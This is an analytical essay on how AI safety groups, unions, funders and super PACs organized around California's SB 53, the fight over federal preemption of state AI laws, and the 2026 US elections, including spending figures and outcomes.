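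*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares the two bills and calls the second "much narrower."

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
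| Main duties | Take safety measures before training, be able to shut the model down, and not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Updating the rules | A new state board could change which models were covered | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |
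| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included, but not for contractors |
| CalCompute | Included | Included, if the legislature funds it |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing for a model could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first offense, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Late in the process, Wiener narrowed SB 53 further to answer opponents. He dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

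These changes did not win over the whole industry. Anthropic, an AI developer, supported the bill because it relied on disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted amendments. They argued that a small developer could also build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The supporters included AI safety organizations, SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 56 supporters, but three of the entries are versions of Encode's name.

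Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three sponsors, and gives CalCompute at least as much attention as safety. The sponsors' work may well have mattered, since they kept attention on the issue and had a bill ready when the experts reported. But two of the three had also sponsored the vetoed bill, so the change in sponsors can't explain much of the difference in outcome. A better explanation is that SB 53 was weaker and followed the advice of the governor's own experts.

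### The alliance against federal preemption

After the 2024 veto of SB 1047, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, asked whether people worried about AI catastrophes should join a "popular front" with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball urged them not to, fearing that AI safety would become another anti-technology cause. Astral Codex Ten, which quotes both, had expected the left to refuse any such alliance but was surprised by how fairly socialist magazines covered the bill.

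In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. The bill threatened laws on chatbots for children, copies of actors' voices, discrimination and catastrophic risk, so groups that had never worked together had the same reason to object.

No single organization convened all of the ban's opponents. Demand Progress, a progressive group, organized a letter from more than 100 organizations. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote their own letter, and 17 Republican governors wrote another. This division of labor made sense, whether or not anyone planned it, because a Republican senator who would ignore a progressive group might listen to a Republican governor. Conservatives who distrusted technology companies, including Steve Bannon,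 a former adviser to President Trump, also campaigned against the ban.

Supporters of the ban then tried to divide its opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. If the deal had held, child safety groups and actors would have had less reason to help the ban's other opponents. Blackburn abandoned it within about a day because she thought it would still leave children and performers unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the alliance's strength, because some of the ban's supporters also voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

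The alliance also had an easier task than supporters of preemption, who had to pass legislation. Its members only had to agree that Congress should leave state laws alone. Most of the alliance's work was joint action, and a group that cared only about children's safety didn't have to take a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Civil rights organizations objected in a joint statement, published by the Lawyers' Committee, that the order would weaken states' ability to protect people, especially Black people and other people of color, from biased and unsafe AI. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

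The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), sent in April 2026 by a watchdog group and 13 child safety, disability rights, technology and AI safety organizations, urged Democrats in Congress to disavow endorsements from Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors preemption. The letter called the super PAC's funders Trump's "biggest backers," an argument chosen for Democrats. A conservative group that opposed preemption could hardly have signed it. An alliance that includes both conservative and liberal groups may have to send separate letters to the two parties, and members may find some of their allies' letters embarrassing.

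The alliance's next test was harder because it was bipartisan. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) covered a June proposal in the House from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would pair federal AI rules with a shorter period of preemption. Groups that agree in rejecting a ten-year ban with nothing in return may disagree about what they would accept in exchange for three years of preemption.

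Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, says in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. If other parents agree with her, opponents will find it hard to repeat what they tried with Blackburn.

The fight was still going on in early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that technology companies had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut but still wanted a single national set of rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a CCIA official debated the head of EPIC and a Utah legislator on December 2.

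### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The preemption fight united groups in opposition, and the Future of Life Institute wanted a text that they could all support. In January 2026, after a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan, about 90 people met secretly at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited participants including union officials, church leaders, progressive organizers and conservative commentators. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), they didn't know who else was coming until they walked in.

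The organizers deliberately left out AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, had noticed that companies came to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. At least 94% of those present approved every position, but the institute had chosen the participants, and leaving out the companies probably made agreement easier.

The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. It contains 34 principles (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026) under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty and holding companies accountable. It lists more than 40 organizations as signers, including the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Public Citizen, ControlAI and PauseAI.

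Participants shared some of the drafting of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped write the text although she couldn't attend the New Orleans meeting. The institute wrote at least a draft of the preamble, which carries its name. Hardin (2026) presented the declaration as defining the principles of a growing movement in the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*.

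It is incomplete as a shared strategy document because, unlike the 2005 marriage plan, it has goals but no steps or timetable. It is closer to HCAN's ten principles, which gave a campaign its starting point. Weingarten seems to see it as a starting point too. She told Nguyen that the people would have to force the government to act and that "you start with a statement of principles." She thought a teachers' union could push for child safety on its own, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and conservatives joined it.

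The institute also commissioned a poll, and support for the principles ranged from 69% to 80%. High support for statements such as keeping humans in charge of AI doesn't show that voters would back a particular law or change their vote over it. The principles leave signers free to act differently. For example, Weingarten's union has an agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data, although the Declaration's organizers excluded companies.

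Signing commits an organization to little, and the institute, as a charity, can't endorse candidates who support the text.

### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

On September 15, 2026, the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly. The announced speakers included Bannon, Blackburn, Weingarten, Garcia, Senator Bernie Sanders and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Curi thought it "far from settled" whether such alliances would affect policy.

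The same day, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a permanent body with a similar name, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its chief executive is Tomicah Tillemann, and its executive director is Lara Galinsky. Five organizations form its steering committee: Mila, a research institute in Quebec; Omidyar Network, a funder; Ergo Impact; the Future of Life Institute; and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded.

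The coalition lists five workstreams:

- coordinating state, federal and international AI policy efforts
- designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair
- helping countries other than the United States and China work together
- developing messages that move people from concern to action
- creating demand and incentives for better AI products

With 50 members, a committee of five and its own staff, the coalition resembles the separate administrative body that Provan and Kenis recommended for large networks. But it may be less separate from its members than Provan and Kenis intended. Project Liberty Institute lists Tillemann as president of both Project Liberty and the institute, and McCourt is another of the coalition's five co-founders. Members who disagree with Project Liberty might wonder whether the chief executive can be impartial.

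The members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative, AI Safety Asia, Aspen Digital and the Atlantic Council. The mix includes more policy institutes than the Declaration's signers did. The workstreams resemble the departments of a large think tank more than the division of labor in a campaign, since none is for litigation, protest or elections. Other groups may be doing that work, but members can't tell from the list which groups are responsible for it.

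All of this describes the structure the coalition has announced. The coalition was less than three months old at the start of December 2026, so it would be unfair to expect a law yet. HCAN was eventually able to show how many calls its state groups had generated and which congressional offices had asked it for help. Early evidence that the coalition was working as a hub might be a bill whose sponsors used its research, or two members that had planned the same project until its staff put them in touch. The coalition describes its plans on its website but gives no results of this kind.

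### The dispute over a children's AI ballot measure

The New Orleans organizers avoided one problem by keeping companies out. In California, Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology, instead worked with OpenAI. The two had proposed rival ballot measures on AI safety for children, and in January 2026 they combined them into a single measure that both would support.

The case for the deal was reasonable. Two measures on the same subject could have confused voters, and OpenAI could have spent heavily to defeat rules it disliked. The case against it was that a company would be helping to write the rules for its own product, and that other child safety groups would find it harder to ask for more once the best-known group had settled.

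The dispute grew when people organizing support for the effort reportedly approached child safety groups without telling them about OpenAI's role. The partnership had been public since January, so a careful group could have found out. But small organizations often decide whether to endorse something based on who else is involved, and some would presumably have refused if they had known. Others might have signed anyway but would have wanted to explain why.

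Common Sense Media had been an ally of AI safety groups on SB 53, which OpenAI had not formally opposed. Working with a company on one bill and against it on another is normal in politics. Concealing a partner is much more damaging, because coalitions depend on groups accepting one another's invitations without investigating each one. A group that has unknowingly lent its name to a company will probably be slower to accept the next invitation, even from an honest organizer.

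### Funders as informal coordinators

Safety groups also face questions about their funding. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving commissioned Soskis's history of the marriage campaign, so it has some knowledge of how funders can organize a movement.

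Open Philanthropy has funded groups that play different roles in AI safety. Pirate Wires reports that it had given the Center for AI Safety nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to the center for help with SB 1047. It also paid for much of the early work of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research, both of which later supported SB 53. A legislator reading the list of supporters might not realize that these two groups had shared a funder, though they may have reached their views independently.

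The evidence doesn't show that the funder was behind the bill, although Pirate Wires treats the money as a sign that it was. A grant that lets a center hire researchers doesn't show that anyone asked the center to write legislation, and Calvin says policymakers' requests led to the Action Fund. Economic Security California Action came to SB 1047 with its own agenda, and an AI safety funder would have had little reason to ask for CalCompute.

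Coefficient is better described as an informal coordinator. It influences which jobs have enough staff, and groups that want its money can see what it values from its published grants. It can also leave unintended gaps, because groups whose work it considers unhelpful, such as disruptive protest, may stay so small that nobody notices the gap. Proving deliberate orchestration would require grant terms that assign tasks, or evidence that groups changed their plans at the funder's request.

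The Future of Life Institute depends on Coefficient much less. In 2021 it received a very large gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, which may help explain how it could afford to build a movement with unions and churches. Having two rich organizations gives the field more than one center, but it also leads to some overlap, as with the two petitions.

Other foundations coordinate openly. In October 2025, ten of them announced Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). They planned to coordinate their grants that fall and pool money the following year in a fund run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (Pollard, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*).

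Omidyar Network belongs to Humanity AI and sits on the Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee, so it can tell other funders what work no coalition member is doing. But members who hope for a grant may be reluctant to disagree with Omidyar. A safety group that Coefficient turns down can apply to Humanity AI instead. However, Humanity AI's foundations emphasize the arts, work, democracy, education and security, so a group that studies only how AI might escape human control could have trouble fitting those priorities.

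## How AI safety groups have organized for elections

The foundations in Humanity AI and charities such as the Future of Life Institute could not back candidates in the 2026 congressional elections, so AI safety supporters who wanted to do so needed other donors and other kinds of organization. An opposing super PAC, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one federal rulebook overriding state AI laws, had started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Public First network appeared a few months later to counter it.

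### Two networks with nearly the same parts

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is at the top of the network. Former House members Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded it. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* describes the group's three super PACs. Public First PAC is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans.

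The 501(c)(4) can lobby, educate the public and accept donations without naming the donors. Public First PAC suits donors who don't mind being named and care more about AI than about which party wins. The other two super PACs exist because Democratic and Republican voters respond to different messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA," while another ad from the AI super PACs called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Neither candidate would have wanted support from a committee that ran both ads.

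The AI industry's network has almost the same structure. Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in elections, traces the design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake and Leading the Future share a strategist.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Bipartisan super PAC | Public First PAC | Leading the Future |
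| Super PAC for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
| Super PAC for Republicans | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna |
| Which part funds the others | The 501(c)(4), mostly | The bipartisan super PAC |

The last row matters most for disclosure, since only the super PACs have to name their donors.

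The super PACs' filings show some of the transfers between affiliated groups. In the first quarter of 2026, Public First PAC gave $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. In the second quarter, it raised about $3.4 million and gave $3.3 million of that to Jobs and Democracy, which also received nearly $10 million from Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm, thus received about $13 million from its affiliates that quarter, while it was spending heavily on a primary in New York. Leading the Future divided its money more evenly, giving each of its party arms $5 million in the first quarter and $10 million in the second.

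Public First was designed to be bipartisan, but about three-quarters of what it had spent by July supported Democrats. Most of that went to one candidate.

### What Anthropic's gifts could pay for

The AI developer Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, so reports from that year put its donations at either $20 million or $40 million, depending on when they were published.

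When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The company's February announcement listed goals such as transparency rules for AI models and export controls on chips, but did not mention this restriction (Anthropic, 2026). Some readers were understandably confused, because Bloomberg Government had run the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

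The restriction doesn't cover Anthropic's employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in May, and the PAC may spend it on candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the PAC more than $2 million.

The restriction's effect on Public First Action depends on what the group would have done without the gifts. Suppose it had $60 million from other donors and planned to spend $20 million of that on public education. If Anthropic pays for the education instead, the group can move that $20 million to elections without breaking any promise.

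Many lawyers assume that a 501(c)(4) must keep its election work below half of its total spending. If they are right, spending Anthropic's $40 million on education also lets Public First Action spend almost another $40 million on elections, provided other donors supply the money. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or Public First Action planned it this way. The restriction still limits Public First Action somewhat, because it could not have used Anthropic's money for elections if its other donors had stopped giving.

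### Donors without names

The main complaint about the network concerns those other donors. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, published in April 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, showed that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic was Public First Action's only publicly known donor, and its money couldn't go to elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from undisclosed donors. With the second-quarter transfer to Jobs and Democracy, the total reached about $15 million by the end of June.

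Transformer found this ironic, because Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It also compared the group unfavorably with Leading the Future, which named the donors behind its election spending. The comparison favors Leading the Future less when the rest of its network is included. Build American AI also keeps its donors private, and Brockman gives in a "personal capacity," which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections.

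Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. A spokesman said the group was amplifying public demand for safeguards while opponents of regulation tried to buy the election, which doesn't answer the complaint. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to the network, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard." It is, and it is also legal. There may be decent reasons for it, since someone at OpenAI might not want to be seen paying to defeat the company president's candidates. But some OpenAI employees did give under their own names, and a group that asks companies to disclose more could at least ask its large donors whether they would mind being named.

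Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that the group said it had raised $20 million in ten days. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so at least $60 million of the $80 million had come from other donors, though some of them may have given to the super PACs and appeared in their filings.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as one problem. It counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, and describes the giving as an open effort to elect candidates. That description ignores the terms of Anthropic's gifts. But the center's demand for clearer disclosure would apply equally to both networks, and Public First Action has not explained why it should be exempt.

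### The other election groups

Several groups outside the network also worked on the elections, and they disagreed about what the problem with AI was. In *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute distinguishes the AI safety faction, which worries that advanced AI could be catastrophic, from "AI populists," who worry mainly about who controls the technology.

Democratic organizers founded the super PAC Guardrails Alliance in mid-2026. Its funders are AI industry workers and two organizations of educators, including the American Federation of Teachers, whose president had helped write the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Declaration did not commit the union to any election work, but the union could pay for some through Guardrails Alliance. A group with a similar name, Guardrails Action, wrote to politicians in October. It warned that they would face "active, mobilized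 opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

Tomorrow Together, another Democratic super PAC, spent only against Republicans. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. The group had announced $4 million in spending by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

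The super PAC Dream NYC supported one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for advanced AI. Its donors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. A government accountability group said Dream NYC's ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination. Close ties alone don't meet the FEC's test for coordination, and Transformer, which reported the concern, did not mention any finding that the super PAC or the campaign had broken the rules.

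After losing his election, Bores founded Who Decides, a nonprofit that organizes but doesn't spend on candidates. It started with $10 million and hopes to raise $20 million more in 2027. Bores said he wanted to bring together the groups Democrats already trust and help them agree on a "shared floor" of policies, while each built its own agenda (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). Who Decides works through existing organizations in 11 battleground states, as HCAN did with its state partners. Bores had seen such a coalition work when 55 organizations supported the RAISE Act.

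Who Decides could become a hub, but it opened on September 15, the same day the Pro-Human AI Coalition announced itself. Who Decides hopes to unite Democratic allies and the coalition hopes to unite a much wider range of organizations, so there may be room for both. Still, a local group that wants to work on AI now has two national bodies offering to connect it with others.

### Agreed roles, overlap and conflict

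The groups divided their work most clearly between supporting allied candidates and opposing others. By July, less than 1% of the Public First network's spending had gone to opposing candidates. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which arrived later, did almost nothing but oppose candidates. The Public First network wants Republican allies, so it can't easily spend the fall attacking Republicans. The Democratic organizers in the newer groups have few Republican allies to lose.

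The groups may have agreed on this, since super PACs can legally plan with one another. But there is little public evidence that they did, and they hardly needed to, because the newer groups could see Public First's habits in its filings before choosing their targets.

The best evidence of deliberate timing is that the two Guardrails groups' letter of demands became public on October 7, the same day Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million in ads against three candidates. Politicians could read the letter's threat and see it carried out at the same time. Public First also relied on an organization outside its own four parts, giving several million dollars to a super PAC that backed Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills, for Congress.

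Guardrails Alliance chose to oppose Aaron Flint in Montana, Jay Feely in Arizona and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, because Leading the Future had backed all three (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Anyone who knew this rule and read Leading the Future's filings could guess where Guardrails Alliance might go next and choose a different race without talking to it.

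The two groups still overlapped in Ohio. Tomorrow Together put Senator Jon Husted on its list, and *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported $2.5 million in ads against him and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas. Guardrails Alliance, which had not named Husted on October 7, also spent against him before the election. The groups' lists had five and six names, and only Husted was on both.

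Two groups attacking the same senator isn't necessarily wasteful, because an Ohio Senate race is expensive and the groups may have reached different voters or made different arguments. The overlap would be a failure if both paid to show similar ads to the same people while a closer race got none. Their lists of targets don't show whether this happened, but the groups could have checked for duplication with a phone call before the ads ran.

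Public First's Republican arm caused a different sort of conflict. By the end of March, it had spent roughly $250,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, while another part of the wider alliance was celebrating an attack on him. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) highlights, among its examples of candidates campaigning on tech accountability, an ad that criticized Ricketts for supporting tax breaks for Meta. A critic commenting on Transformer's April article thought the network was also helping conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republicans, and putting off allies on the left by spending in divisive primaries.

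The argument for backing Republicans is that a safety law needs votes from both parties in most years, and an issue tied to one party stalls whenever that party loses. A group that only wants Democrats to win doesn't have to worry about this. The disagreement is about strategy, so better communication might not have ended it.

Guardrails Alliance has a harder conflict with Public First, though neither attacked the other. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic," but Public First's largest known donor is an AI company. Voters who learn to distrust AI money may distrust it regardless of which side it supports.

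### The New York primary

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Counts of the total differ, partly because some include other committees. Fortune (2026) put spending by both AI factions at $27 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries nationwide.

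The winner was Micah Lasher, whom neither side had spent heavily to elect. In his victory speech, he told both "big AI companies" that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either.

Leading the Future could claim that it had beaten a leading supporter of regulation, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First lost its most expensive race and still got a congressman who agreed with much of its program. For the safety side, the $15 million might have done more in a race against an opponent of regulation. But if nobody had defended Bores, other legislators might have concluded that writing an AI safety law would bring $8 million in spending against them and no help.

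Both networks did better in most of their other primaries. By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still waiting for theirs to be held, according to CNBC. Most of Public First's candidates had also won. These records mostly reflect the networks' skill at picking likely winners.

### The November results

Using FEC filings through November 6, Gage counted $44.4 million in spending by AI safety and populist committees over the whole election cycle, against $27.9 million by the industry's committees. People had expected the reverse, since the safety groups were far behind in fundraising in July. Leading the Future had lost some donors by then. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after pressure from OpenAI employees, and the network finished with just over $20 million unspent.

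The figures come from a tracker that collects FEC data automatically every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. They cover reported spending on candidates and exclude public education of the kind Anthropic paid for. A rival tracker counted $79 million across 68 seats.

| Group | General-election record |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
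| Public First network, Democrats | Won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado |
| Public First network, Republicans | Mostly lost; Ricketts was the exception |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six of its targets lost |

The industry's largest loss was in South Carolina, where Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to the FEC records Gage used.

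The two populist committees' results look the most impressive. They defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage records this as 11 for 11, counting Husted twice.

Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, according to Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) reports that the main super PACs for House and Senate Democrats put 91% and 100% of their general-election money behind winners, while their Republican counterparts put 4% and 3% behind winners. This gap reflects the Democratic sweep more than any difference in strategists' skill at buying advertisements.

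If each vulnerable Republican had a 90% chance of losing regardless of what the AI groups did, someone who picked nine of them and spent nothing would have had about a 39% chance of seeing all nine lose. That figure assumes the races were independent. In a wave election, races tend to move together, which makes a perfect record more likely.

Public First provides a better comparison because it backed both parties. Its Democratic candidates won and most of its Republican candidates lost, even though the two sides shared many donors. The candidates and districts differed, so this isn't an experiment, but party explains the results much better than the quality or quantity of the network's ads does.

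The wave doesn't explain why Jimmy Gomez, the one Democrat on the populists' lists, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance might have made a difference, or the anger at established politicians that helped challengers elsewhere might have, but we can't tell which from one race.

Others also spent money on similar messages. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads on tech accountability, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56% of those who answered NBC's exit poll rated AI and data centers as a major or even crucial influence on how they voted. AI as an issue may well have helped Democrats win, but that doesn't show that AI committees helped, especially since together they accounted for only about 2% of outside spending on congressional races.

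A fairer test would compare the swing against the committees' targets with the swing against similar Republicans they did not target. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the committees may have chosen people who were already vulnerable over AI. The committees also wanted to change how legislators behave, and it was too early to tell whether they had succeeded.

### The statement against Anthropic

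On November 18, two weeks after the election, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, 2026). Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that the company had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally in February 2026. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

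Anthropic also made its first gift to Public First Action in February. The company presented it as support for rules that would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and by July it wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Its critics could agree with all of that and still think it should not be building the models so fast. The Center for AI Safety had already promised to deliver a petition whose leaders want a global slowdown, so the dispute is about what AI safety requires as well as one company's conduct.

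The statement put two parts of the field publicly at odds. The center's lobbying affiliate had sponsored SB 1047. One of the signers, Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had kept AI companies out of its meeting in New Orleans. Public First Action had taken $40 million from Anthropic, the company the signers were criticizing. The signers also included accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and presumably had other reasons for disliking Anthropic.

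A movement can use both groups that take money from Anthropic and groups that don't. Those that don't can criticize Anthropic freely, while Public First can pay for work they can't afford. Their criticism of Anthropic also makes it harder to dismiss AI safety as a front for one company's business interests. Citation Needed reports that critics make this charge about Public First's policies.

But the arrangement creates a problem for Public First. When its lobbyists ask a senator to support a safety bill, an opponent can now point out that prominent safety advocates consider its largest known donor, Anthropic, unsafe. Public First will look like the company's representative if it defends Anthropic, but it may lose the money if it joins the criticism. Naming its other large donors would help by showing senators how much of the network's support comes from people with no stake in the company.
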